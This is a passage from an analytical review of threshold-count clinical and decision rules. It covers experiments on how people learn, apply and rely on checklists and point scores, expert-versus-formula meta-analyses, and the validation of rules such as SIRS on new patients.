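The data sets also tend to favour short rules. Someone has usually removed most of the variables before a public data set reaches a researcher, so a short rule loses little by leaving out some of those that remain. The heart disease data have 13 items, all chosen because cardiologists thought they mattered, and Chi and Birbil illustrate their method on 150,000 borrowers with ten facts about each. Hospital records are richer, with around 74 measurements for each patient in most of the AgentScore tasks, but a real chart also holds scans, notes and drug orders, and complex models may gain most from those. The number of variables does not fully explain how much complex models gain, though, because XGBoost's largest lead over a checklist came in the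 kidney failure data, which have just 17 variables. Perhaps the risk there depends on combinations of findings, which no count can represent, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this.

Most of these tests also draw the training and test patients from the same records, so both rules are tested at the hospital they were trained in. An exception is the cystic fibrosis checklist described in the first section, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built on British patients and tested on Canadian ones, where its AUC was 0.60. In real use, some results are also missing. When the same researchers removed a quarter of the measurements at random, the intensive care checklist's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.69. AgentScore treats a missing result as a "no", so a patient who hasn't been properly examined can look safer than one with a complete chart.

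The last difficulty is that the outcomes in the records don't depend on illness alone. Doctors decide whether a patient receives drugs to raise blood pressure, so a checklist that predicts this treatment well is predicting what doctors do, including their mistakes. A long hospital stay may reflect severe illness or the lack of a nursing home bed. Deaths are less ambiguous, but doctors treat the patients they think are in danger, and those they save are recorded as survivors. A rule fitted to these records can classify a dangerous sign as harmless because patients who had it always got help quickly, and a complex model can reproduce this error more fully because it fits the records more closely.

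## Experiments on how people combine criteria without an aid

A card that tells a doctor to count five criteria is most useful if doctors would not count them anyway, but the way people classify everyday things gives some reason to expect that they would. In *A Toothful of Concepts*, Porello, Kutz and colleagues point out that an elephant without tusks is still an elephant, because it has enough of the other features. In *Family resemblances* (1975), Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of birds, fruit, tools and other everyday things. They reported that the examples people thought most typical of a category shared the most attributes with its other members. If people recognize things by roughly adding up their features, they should find it easy to learn a category defined by a count.

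### Learning a two-of-three rule

Psychologists call two categories *linearly separable* if a weighted point score with a threshold can sort every member correctly. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) reports four experiments, which gave no evidence that people learn such categories more easily than others.

The fourth experiment, reported in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, 2020), used the simplest possible count. Thirty-two people tried to learn to sort photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and type of smile. For half of them the correct answers followed a two-of-three rule, and for the other half no point score could produce the correct answers. The two groups made similar numbers of errors, and neither learned much. Only 11 of the 32 people managed two error-free rounds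 in 18. The group without a countable rule was right 65% of the time, about what they would have scored by using only one feature.

Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, using plain geometric figures and 25 rounds of training. After each answer, the students learned whether they were right. The table shows one version of the task, and the researchers varied which features served which role.

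| Figure | Category under the count | Category under the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| small white triangle | A | A |
| small black square | A | B |
| large white square | A | A |
| small black triangle | B | A |
| large white triangle | B | B |
| large black square | B | B |

In the middle column, a figure belongs to B if it has at least two of three features: large, black and triangular. No score can reproduce the last column, because the large white square and the small black triangle, both in A, have the same features between them as the large white triangle and the small black square, both in B. The same contradiction arose earlier with confusion, urea, breathing and blood pressure.

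The students found the count harder. Those who used it gave 75% correct answers during training, against 81% for students with the other rule, and 84% against 92% in a final test without feedback. One likely reason is that each figure in the middle column differs in only one feature from two others in the table, both in the opposite category, so someone who sorts by resemblance will keep making mistakes.

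The final test also included two figures that the students had never seen, a small white square with none of the three features and a large black triangle with all of them. A student who counted the features would put the first in A and the second in B. Of the 144 students who had trained on the count, 55 did so, 45 did the opposite and 44 put both figures in the same category. Even the 67 students who sorted all six familiar figures correctly did no better than chance on the new ones. The reversed answers could follow from a different rule, since "A has an odd number of the features" also fits the six training figures. But most students had more likely memorized the six figures and never noticed a count.

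Six figures are easy to memorize, but a doctor sees thousands of different patients. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) repeated earlier studies using larger categories that differed more clearly from each other, and concluded that people may rely on something like a weighted sum more often under those conditions. Nobody told the students in these experiments to count, so the results concern whether people discover a counting rule from examples, which is roughly the position of a doctor learning from experience.

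### Sorting things freely

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, asked students to sort a set of things into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural, so there was no correct answer. The first of their seven experiments used ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two of the animals were opposites on all four features, and each of the other eight differed from one of those two in a single feature. Grouping the animals by overall resemblance therefore means applying an "at least three of four" rule.

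Medin and colleagues expected this to be a common choice, but every student divided the animals by a single feature, such as the number of legs.

The researchers then tried to stop students from sorting by a single feature. With six features instead of four, 19 of 20 students still used one. Telling students to use all the features made no difference. In another experiment, the researchers said that the animals came from two genetically related groups and asked students to think about how each feature might help an animal survive. For some students, they also labelled the best-adapted member of each group. Of the 50 students, 49 still sorted by a single feature. For the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each feature three values, so that no single feature could divide the animals evenly. Fourteen of 41 students still sorted on a single basis. Some of them compared medium-length tails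 for tiny differences in the drawing, and one went by how far each animal was from the top of its card. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) builds this habit into a model in which people begin by looking for one defining feature.

Students did combine features once they saw why the features belonged together. In one experiment, students sorted descriptions of women, each made up of four traits linked to being outgoing or shy. When the wording varied between descriptions, 10 of 14 students grouped the women by overall resemblance. When the descriptions reused the same few words, only 3 of 12 did, but 8 of 13 did if they were told that half of the women were extroverts. In another experiment, 9 of 24 students sorted animals by overall resemblance after hearing that half of the animals could fly, because they could then see feathers, a small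 body and a beak as parts of one design.

Free sorting measures what people prefer to do rather than what they are able to do, and a single feature is a sensible way to sort cartoon animals. The effect of a theme probably carries over to medicine, though. A doctor who knows that confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure can all come from a severe infection has a reason to consider them together. No similar explanation links the criteria in the readmission checklist described earlier, which include a long hospital stay, mood problems and substance abuse. People would be less likely to combine those criteria by themselves, so a written count may help more there.

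### Choices that fit a count

People choosing between products or job applicants often begin by discarding the unsuitable ones. Researchers had long described two rules for doing this, "all of" and "any of". In *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, Kohli and Jedidi (2005) added the cases in between, where an option must be satisfactory on at least t of m attributes. Someone who finds too few acceptable flats can lower t instead of lowering the standard for rent or location.

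Their model allows for inconsistency by giving each level of an attribute, such as a low price or a one-year warranty, a probability that a person finds it acceptable. Let p₁ be the probability that an option passes on the first attribute. Then

P(at least t passes) = p₁ × P(at least t − 1 passes on the rest) + (1 − p₁) × P(at least t passes on the rest).

The computer applies this formula again to the remaining attributes until none are left. Suppose t is 2 and an option has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of passing on three attributes. If it passes on the first, it must pass on at least one of the other two, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it fails on the first, it must pass on both of the others, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

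To estimate the model, the computer finds the probabilities that make the recorded decisions most likely for each possible threshold t, then keeps the t that fits best. In simulations where the true rule was three of five, this procedure found the right threshold about 97% of the time.

Kohli and Jedidi applied the model to 326 people in a commercial study of personal computers. Each person saw eight sets of three computers, described by brand, performance, warranty, repair service and price, and chose one computer or none from each set. A threshold of four acceptable attributes out of five fitted best. Nearly everyone accepted above-average performance, a five-year warranty and on-site repairs, so a new computer with all three needs only an acceptable price or brand to reach the threshold. At the highest price, the probability that a buyer considers such a computer is 84% with the most popular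 brand name and 53% with the least popular. At the lowest price, it is above 97% with either name, so the brand hardly matters.

These results are decent evidence that the choices look like the output of a count, but weak evidence that anybody counted. A standard model in which each attribute adds to a computer's appeal fitted slightly worse overall, but predicted the share choosing each option about as well as the counting model. If the most popular brand cut its price from the highest level to the lowest, the standard model predicts that its market share would rise by 29 percentage points, while the counting model predicts a rise of 9. Only a real price change could show which is right. Kohli and Jedidi also had to assume that all 326 people used the same threshold and had the same probabilities, and a mixture of people with different habits might produce a similar average.

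Kohli and Jedidi's other example predicts which of 569 patients' breast lumps were cancerous from seven measurements of cell nuclei, each graded low, medium or high. The best rule required two of the seven and was right for about 94.5% of patients held back from the fitting, against 93.5% for logistic regression. The two methods can disagree about an individual. For a hypothetical patient with a low maximum cell radius, few concave points and high values on everything else, logistic regression gives a cancer risk of 0.2%. Kohli and Jedidi report a risk above 61% from the counting model, but they got it by adding two probabilities, and their own formula gives 54%. No patient in the data had this combination. The example shows only that a disease can follow a count, and doesn't test how doctors combine the measurements.

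Psychologists use the term *tallying* for counting as a mental shortcut. It is the equal-weights method from the comparison on 20 data sets, done in the head. Unlike a threshold-count rule, it compares the counts for two options and needs no fixed threshold.

In laboratory experiments by Arndt Bröder and others, tallying best described the choices of only a minority of participants. Participants shifted towards take-the-best, which relies on the first fact that separates the options, when they had to pay for each fact or recall the facts from memory. Experience may have a similar effect. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami reported in 2009 that students judging which of two houses a burglar would choose tended to weigh several features, while police officers and convicted burglars tended to rely on one. People therefore seem most likely to tally when they can see all the facts and do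 not know which matter most. Those conditions are rare on a busy ward, where results arrive one at a time.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgements with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which covered about 20 studies. Grove and Meehl (1996) revisit that evidence in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and report that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study. Meehl had originally counted one study in the experts' favour, but it contained a statistical error and should have been a tie.

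The earliest comparison used Burgess's count of parole factors. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which men would keep parole and much worse at predicting which would break it. They also made no prediction for many men, while the count gave one for everyone. The count had an advantage because Burgess had used the records of the same men to work out which factors were favourable. Grove and Meehl overlook this and write that expert opinion had determined which were favourable. The advantage was probably small because there were so many men.

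In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades after an interview. They also had an eight-page form about each student's life and many test results. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

A 1941 study by Wittman comes closest to isolating how people combine evidence. Wittman made a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, with points based on how much importance earlier studies had given each item. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who recovered fully and 85% of those who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for 52% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists'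 forecasts influenced the later ratings of how patients had done, which would have given the psychiatrists an advantage. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as a judgement about the patient's character type, which suggests that the psychiatrists lost accuracy in combining their impressions.

Grove later led a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. In the version that Grove and Meehl describe, a method counted as better in a study only if its advantage was at least equivalent to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%.

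| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly better | 8 | 6% |

In the final report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also favoured formulas, by 13% in its strictest sample.

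About half of the studies in this literature were ties between clinicians and formulas, so Grove and Meehl's description of it as "almost 100% consistent" is too strong. They count ties in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But by their own figures, an automated interpretation of a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour did the same job in 10 to 40 minutes, or for $5 to $20.

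The best-known defence of experts is that they can notice a rare fact that settles the matter. In Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl's answer to this defence was that experts see such exceptions too often, and so overrule the formula when they shouldn't. The meta-analysis gives this answer some support. In most of its studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. The eight studies in which experts predicted better than the formula had no obvious feature in common. Training and experience did little to improve experts' performance relative to the formulas.

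Average accuracy is a poor test of this defence, however. If a decisive fact turns up in one patient in a hundred, an expert who always spots it gains at most one percentage point, far below the margin that Grove and Meehl required for a win, yet that patient may be the one whose life depends on the decision. But an expert who spots the rare fact and wrongly overrules the formula for three of the other 99 patients ends up two percentage points less accurate than the formula.

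Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians cannot use both a formula and their own judgment when the two disagree, contrary to the claim that good clinicians use both. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. It can have a policy for such cases, such as overruling the formula only for reasons on a written list, but it would need to check whether that policy beats the formula alone.

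Most of the formulas in the meta-analysis were not threshold-count rules. Weighted formulas gave the best results, and unweighted sums did not seem to work as well. The advantage over experts seems to come mainly from combining the evidence the same way every time, by a method fixed in advance, which a count does and unaided people seldom do. How much a doctor gains from a checklist is harder to judge, because these studies compared experts with formulas that nobody could overrule. A doctor using CURB-65 still has to decide whether the patient is confused, add up the points correctly and choose whether to follow the total.

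## Experiments on whether people understand the rules

A doctor using CURB-65 doesn't have to work out how to combine the signs, but still has to apply the rule correctly. Researchers have tested whether people can apply a rule, whether they can predict how a change in the case would change the answer, and whether they like the rule. Most of the experiments used related rules, such as point scores, decision trees and formulas with decimal weights, rather than plain counts. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) showed people a plain count for spotting bad loans and online fraud, but did not ask them to apply it to a borrower.

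### Tooth expressions against lists of alternatives

Logicians have their own notation for "enough of these conditions hold". Kutz, in *The Perceptron and the Tooth*, traces it to the psychological theory that people decide whether something belongs to a category by adding up evidence from features of differing importance. The symbol, ∇∇, looks like a pair of teeth, so its users speak of *tooth expressions*. CURB-65 with a threshold of three is

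∇∇₃(C : 1, U : 1, R : 1, B : 1, A : 1)

The small 3 is the count threshold, and the number after each colon is the weight of that criterion. The expression covers a person if the weights of the criteria they meet add up to at least 3. The 71-year-old woman with pneumonia meets U, B and A, so it covers her. Because weights can be any numbers, the notation can express every threshold-count rule and every point score. Any rule written this way can also be written with "and", "or" and "not", but this notation is shorter.

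Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues use Florida's felony score sheet as their example in *Two Knowledge-driven Approaches to Explaining Black-box Models*. They write the rule for compulsory prison as ∇∇₄₄(CocainePrimary : 16, ModerateInjuries : 18, …) and call this far simpler and more readable than a version in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It is shorter, but it gives the wrong answer for a defendant with exactly 44 points, because the rule applies to totals above 44 and the symbol means "at least 44". The threshold should be slightly higher, such as 44.1.

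*Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri, 2022) compares how readable people find tooth expressions and DNF rules. A workshop paper from the same year, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Tooth Expressions*, describes the design. Respondents did two classification tasks using definitions written either as tooth expressions or as one of several types of DNF. The researchers recorded respondents' accuracy, speed and confidence, and how understandable respondents found each form.

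Respondents were generally faster with tooth expressions, and those less familiar with logic also found them more understandable. The results depended on the task, the type of DNF and the respondents' background, although Righetti and colleagues had expected tooth expressions to be more interpretable in general. They also measured mistakes and confidence, but do not say that tooth expressions improved either. Kutz, who developed the notation with Righetti and Porello, summarizes the study as some evidence that people without formal training in logic find tooth expressions easier to understand. That goes a little too far, since the less experienced respondents reported their own impression of understanding.

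The count is faster because it never takes more than five checks. In the DNF version of "at least three of five" from the first section, only the ninth of the ten alternatives fits the woman with pneumonia, so a reader who starts at the top has to reject eight others before finding it. For a patient with two points, the reader has to reject all ten.

It also makes sense that the type of DNF mattered, because the same rule can be written at very different lengths. The shortest DNF for this rule is the list of ten alternatives, which mentions criteria 30 times. Another standard form lists every qualifying combination in full, including the criteria that do *not* hold, and has 16 alternatives of five conditions each, or 80 mentions. A tooth expression will look much better compared with the longer list. It should also look better the closer the rule is to a count, and no comparison is possible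 for a rule such as "(C and U) or (R and B)", which no point score can express. The experiment therefore supports threshold notation for rules that are essentially thresholds. It tested weighted expressions, and a plain count might do even better because it doesn't require adding unequal numbers.

### Carrying out a rule

Programmers often meet such rules as conditions in code, and researchers who study programmers distinguish two levels of understanding. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes them as interpretation, which means knowing what each instruction does, and comprehension, which means being able to explain in abstract terms what the whole achieves. The paper warns that a person can find a technical error by scanning code without understanding the whole. Baron and Feitelson (2026), in *Tracing vs. comprehension*, apply a similar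 distinction to Boolean expressions, which are conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Someone could correctly trace the ten alternatives of "at least three of five" for a hundred patients without noticing that they amount to a count, and a person who understands the count could still add it up wrongly when tired.

A rule's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to understand. In *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024) gave logical expressions to 205 professional developers and found that the time they needed varied significantly between expressions of similar size. The study focused on "not", which can make a condition harder to read. A count is easy to negate, because the opposite of "at least three of the five hold" is "at least three of the five fail", which is another count. To negate a DNF rule, a reader has to swap every "and"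 with every "or" and put "not" in front of each condition.

In a 2011 article in *Decision Support Systems*, Johan Huysmans and colleagues had 51 business students solve classification problems using decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules or "oblique" rules. Oblique rules compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, so they are the closest of the four to a point score. Students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most found tables the easiest to use. Weighted sums did worse than tables, but this may not be true of counts. The study also found that larger models made people slower and less accurate, and a table can be large for a count rule. It lists combinations of conditions and the answer for each, so "at least three of five" would take up to 32 entries.

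In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different kinds of complexity. In six online experiments with about 150 people each, participants worked with lists of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts the rules defined, and how often the same condition was repeated. New concepts slowed people down most, followed by longer rules, while repetition had little consistent effect. Accuracy changed much less than time. If the same holds for counts, the main drawback of the ten-alternative list is its length, not its repetition of each criterion six times. Criteria that combine several measurements, like some in AgentScore's heart failure checklist, would also slow people down, even though the checklist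 has only six lines.

The study of wine and mushrooms by Bin Rawshan and colleagues reports the most detailed accuracy figures, though it compared decision trees with lists of weights and did not test a count rule. Participants tried to predict an AI's answer 40 times, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation matched the AI in 90% of them, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90%. With the tree on the screen, people were right 78.7% of the time about mushrooms and 74.8% about wine. From memory, both figures fell to 63.9%. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation on the screen. They did better than the tree group on wine when working from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), but worse on mushrooms when the explanation was on the screen (65.6% against 78.7%).

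Interviews with 24 students in an earlier stage of the project suggest why weights were easier to remember. Several students ignored the numbers and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against. This is close to counting, and it worked fairly well on wine. Others tried to estimate the total and got stuck when it came out near zero. A count has whole-number totals, so such close calls cannot arise, although someone can still be unsure whether a criterion holds.

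These accuracy figures cover only people who passed a simple comprehension check after the tutorial. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 volunteers who failed the check, nearly half of everyone who took it. That failure rate may be the study's most important result for judging how well untrained people understand explanations like these. Inattention among online volunteers may explain part of it, but a busy official with a new form can be inattentive too.

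Tests of this kind also have to stop people from answering without the rule. In *AtomEx* (2026), thirty volunteers received scorecards for image-recognition models, each of which detected one particular thing in photos. A coloured region earned points if it covered enough of the photo, and the model answered yes if the total reached a threshold. The volunteers studied each card with six solved examples and then predicted the model's answers on new photos. The researchers never told them what the model detected, because anyone who knew it detected school buses, for example, could have ignored the points and looked for a bus.

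The three cards look more complicated than they are.

| Model detects | Points on the card | Needed | Smaller points that give the same answers | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | blue, green, purple 4; orange 3; red 1 | 4 | blue, green, purple 2; orange, red 1 | 2 |
| Beagle | red 5; blue, orange, green, purple 2 | 6 | red 2; the others 1 | 3 |
| School bus | blue, orange, green 4; red, purple, brown 2 | 5 | blue, orange, green 2; the others 1 | 3 |

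On the beagle card, for example, red plus any other region reaches the threshold, and so do any three of the others. With the smaller points, the rule is almost a plain count, except that red counts twice. Anyone designing a card by computer could make this simplification automatically without losing accuracy.

### Foreseeing the effect of a change

Before their group ran the tooth experiment, Confalonieri and colleagues predicted that people would easily follow a tree to its answer but might struggle to say what would have happened if one condition had been different. They expected a threshold expression to be harder to take in at first, but to show directly which factors push the answer up or down, and by how much.

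Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results for wine fit the second half of that prediction. When participants had to change one feature to flip the AI's answer, those with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those with trees 26.8%. For mushrooms there was no significant difference. Some attempts failed because the explanations only approximated the AI, so a change that was just big enough according to the explanation might not flip the AI's answer. A count on a card does not approximate another model, so a correct calculation always gives the rule's answer.

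In the interviews, some students also took a shortcut and repeated whatever change had worked on the previous case. A computer model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the main results suggests that people with trees did this in about 43% of cases, and that it was the least successful strategy.

Reusing the last answer would also fail with a count, because a single change flips the answer only when the total is at the threshold or one short of it. A user therefore has to know both the total and which way each criterion works. The comprehension test by Lumadjeng and colleagues falls short on this point.

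The researchers began with a formula that predicts loan defaults by raising each of a borrower's measurements to some power and multiplying the results. They cut it from 42 measurements to seven and then rewrote it in three simpler forms. The last column gives the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which is higher for rules that catch many defaults while flagging few good borrowers. A useless rule would score about 0.10 on these loans, and a perfect one would score 1.

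| Form | What it contains | Accuracy on loans |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | seven measurements, each with a power such as 1.92 or −0.12 | 0.885 |
| Directional rule | a sentence that lists which of the seven should be high and which low | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points; flag at 11 or more | 0.329 |
| Count | flag if at least 6 of the 7 conditions hold | 0.300 |

The respondents were 36 people, mostly from finance or AI research. When asked how a particular condition would affect the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time with every form of the rule, including the formula with powers of 1.92. The test was too easy to show differences between the forms, and it measured only whether people knew the direction of an effect.

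Passing the comprehension test shows little about whether someone can predict a rule's decisions. A borrower who has paid a lot of interest and little in total, but meets none of the other conditions, has 10 points on the scorecard and 2 on the count. If the last payment was also small, the scorecard total rises to 12, which is over the threshold, while the count rises to 3, which is still below its threshold. Someone who knows that a small last payment is a bad sign would pass the test for both rules, but would be wrong about one of them if they predicted the same outcome for both. Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven conditions, the scorecard flags 39 and the count flags 8.

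### Liking a rule and deciding well with it

Respondents in the loan and fraud study rated all three simplified forms as easier to understand than the formula. Lumadjeng and colleagues then asked them which they would prefer to use in practice. The 14 people from finance chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and one of the point-based forms in 29%. The 20 AI researchers instead favored the point-based forms, choosing them in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. These figures combine the scorecard and the count, so they don't show how often people chose the count alone. The groups are also small, and the finance group's 57% represents 16 answers.

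The finance group preferred the directional rule, but nobody can carry it out as written, so it is hard to treat their preference as a sign of understanding. The rule is to predict default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on through seven measurements, with no cut points and no explanation of what to do when only four of the seven fit. A reader might reasonably think that all seven must hold. When Lumadjeng and colleagues tested the rule's accuracy, they used a calculation on the exact measurements, and the written rule does not include that calculation. The cards for the count and the scorecard also used only "high" and "low", but they did specify how many conditions or points were enough.

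The directional rule was more accurate than the point-based forms because it kept the exact measurements. Lumadjeng and colleagues split each measurement at its median to make the count and the scorecard, a practice that had also hurt Zhang's optimal checklists. On a data set of card payments, where only 0.17% were fraudulent, the count scored 0.017 and the directional rule 0.621. A condition that half of all payments meet is little help in finding the one in 600 that is fraudulent. The researchers chose simple medians to isolate the loss in accuracy, and better cut points would narrow the gap.

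People do not necessarily prefer shorter rules either. For *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (2020), Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers about which of two rules seemed more plausible. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas a weak preference for longer ones. They link this to the *conjunction fallacy*, people's tendency to find a detailed description more probable than a vague one that includes it. Their rules required every condition to hold, so each extra condition made the rule apply to fewer cases. Adding a criterion to a count with a fixed threshold instead flags more people. A committee that lengthens a checklist to make it look more convincing may therefore cause more false alarms without intending to.

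How a rule looks can also change how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model as either a DNF rule or a point score. The two always gave the same answers, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using non-integer weights, people behaved much as they did with the DNF rule. For example, a score with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 gives the same answers as one with weights 2.1, 0.9 and 1.2 and the same threshold, but the second looks as if it needs more care.

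This finding is serious for threshold-count rules because simplicity is their main selling point. Righetti and colleagues' respondents found the threshold form quick, and those who knew little logic also found it clear. Skirzynski and colleagues' participants may have had the same impression and stopped checking. Relying more on a rule is good when the rule is better than the person, as Meehl's evidence suggests it often is, so the important question is whether people rely on rules when they shouldn't. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) addressed this by accounting for people's prior beliefs and calculating how much reliance was reasonable given the information they had. People relied too much on interpretable models, and the excess differed between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

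In the largest experiments in this area, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or did not. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at. The models computed a price as a weighted sum, so they resemble a checklist less than a point score does. Still, the experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model's answer without making better decisions.

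### Scoring lists that experts build themselves

A *scoring list* is a point score that a person can stop partway through. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), by Jonas Hanselle and colleagues, describes a list of criteria in a fixed order, each worth a whole number of points. Each stage has its own table that turns every possible total into a probability, so the user can read off a probability after every answer. Within each table, the probability must never fall as the total rises, because users would distrust a score in which more points meant a lower chance.

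For example, 10% of patients have the invented disease from the section on mathematics, and each of its three criteria counts one point.

| Criteria checked so far | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | | | |
| A | 2.7% | 14.3% | | |
| A and B | 1.4% | 7.7% | 33.3% | |
| A, B and C | 0.9% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 66.7% |

Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a patient meets neither A nor B, the doctor can stop testing, because even with C the risk would only be 5.3%. If the patient meets both, the doctor can also stop, because even without C the risk would be 25%. Only the 55% of patients who meet exactly one of the two need the test for C, which saves money if that test is an expensive scan.

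In *Human-AI Co-Construction of Interpretable Predictive Models* (Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2024), seven university advisers built such lists. Each adviser first estimated the chances that ten students would complete their degrees. The adviser then made a list of up to five criteria in a web tool, which could suggest criteria and points from the records of past students, and used the list to estimate ten chances again. The records covered 1,804 German students, 65.2% of whom had succeeded. The table uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

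| Adviser | Brier score alone | Brier score with own list | Seconds per student alone | Seconds per student with own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 111 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 63 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 75 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 54 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 45 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 42 | 37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 19 | 105 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.24 | 59 | 67 |

Heid and colleagues conclude that the lists made advisers slightly more accurate and slower, but the evidence for both is thin. Answering 50% for every student would score 0.25, which is better than the advisers' average without the lists, and answering 65% every time would score about 0.23, which is better than their average with the lists. Lists built entirely by computer averaged 0.26. The information about the students was evidently too weak for anyone to predict much from it. Four of the seven advisers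 were faster with their lists, and the average time rose only because of one adviser. Without that adviser, it fell from 65 seconds to 61.

The advisers' comments as they worked are more useful, because they show where people have trouble with yes/no criteria. Some did not know how to apply the criterion "male" to a female student, though an unmet criterion simply adds nothing to the count. There was also confusion about whether a high or low final school grade was good. One adviser had included part-time study because it improved the list's measured performance, then realized that hardly any of the students in front of them studied part-time. Participants in an experiment with ready-made abstract rules would not have these problems, but a doctor or official with a new checklist could have all three right away.

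Heid, Kornowicz and several of the same colleagues later published *MSL*, which extended scoring lists to questions with more than two answers. They also compiled a data set suited to studies with non-experts, and compared the lists' accuracy with that of participants working without AI help. This comparison does not test whether the participants could have used a list.

The seven advisers did use their lists, but did not always accept the results. One saw a probability of 86%, felt encouraged to move further from the average than before, and settled on 75%. For another student, the same adviser's list gave a 0% chance of finishing an engineering degree. The adviser objected that somebody always manages it and put the chance at 60%. The objection to 0% was correct, since a few dozen failures in the records cannot prove that success is impossible. But 60% is close to the average for all students,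 so the adviser had discarded the list's information about this one.

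## Checks of clinical rules on new patients

The student advisers had ten cases each on which to judge their lists. A hospital can test a published rule by applying it, unchanged, to thousands of patients whom the rule's designers never saw. This kind of *cohort study* includes everyone in a defined group, such as all admissions to an intensive care unit over several years, and compares the rule's result for each person with the outcome. It can measure how many deaths the rule would have missed, whether risk jumps at the count threshold, whether criteria that earn the same point carry the same risk, and whether another method would have done better on the same people.

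A cohort study can't establish that using the rule helps anyone. Suppose a rule flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would die without extra care, and doctors act on the flag and save 20 of them. Then 10 of the 100 flagged patients die. If 10% of the unflagged patients also die, a researcher comparing death rates would conclude that the rule cannot tell the two groups apart, although it led doctors to save 20 lives. The study's records also leave out anyone who never reached the unit, and for some diseases the "true" diagnosis used to check the rule is only an expert's opinion.

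### The two-of-four rule for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In 1992 two American medical societies defined severe sepsis as infection with organ failure and at least two of four signs of inflammation, the SIRS criteria (for *systemic inflammatory response syndrome*):

- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
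- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or many immature white cells

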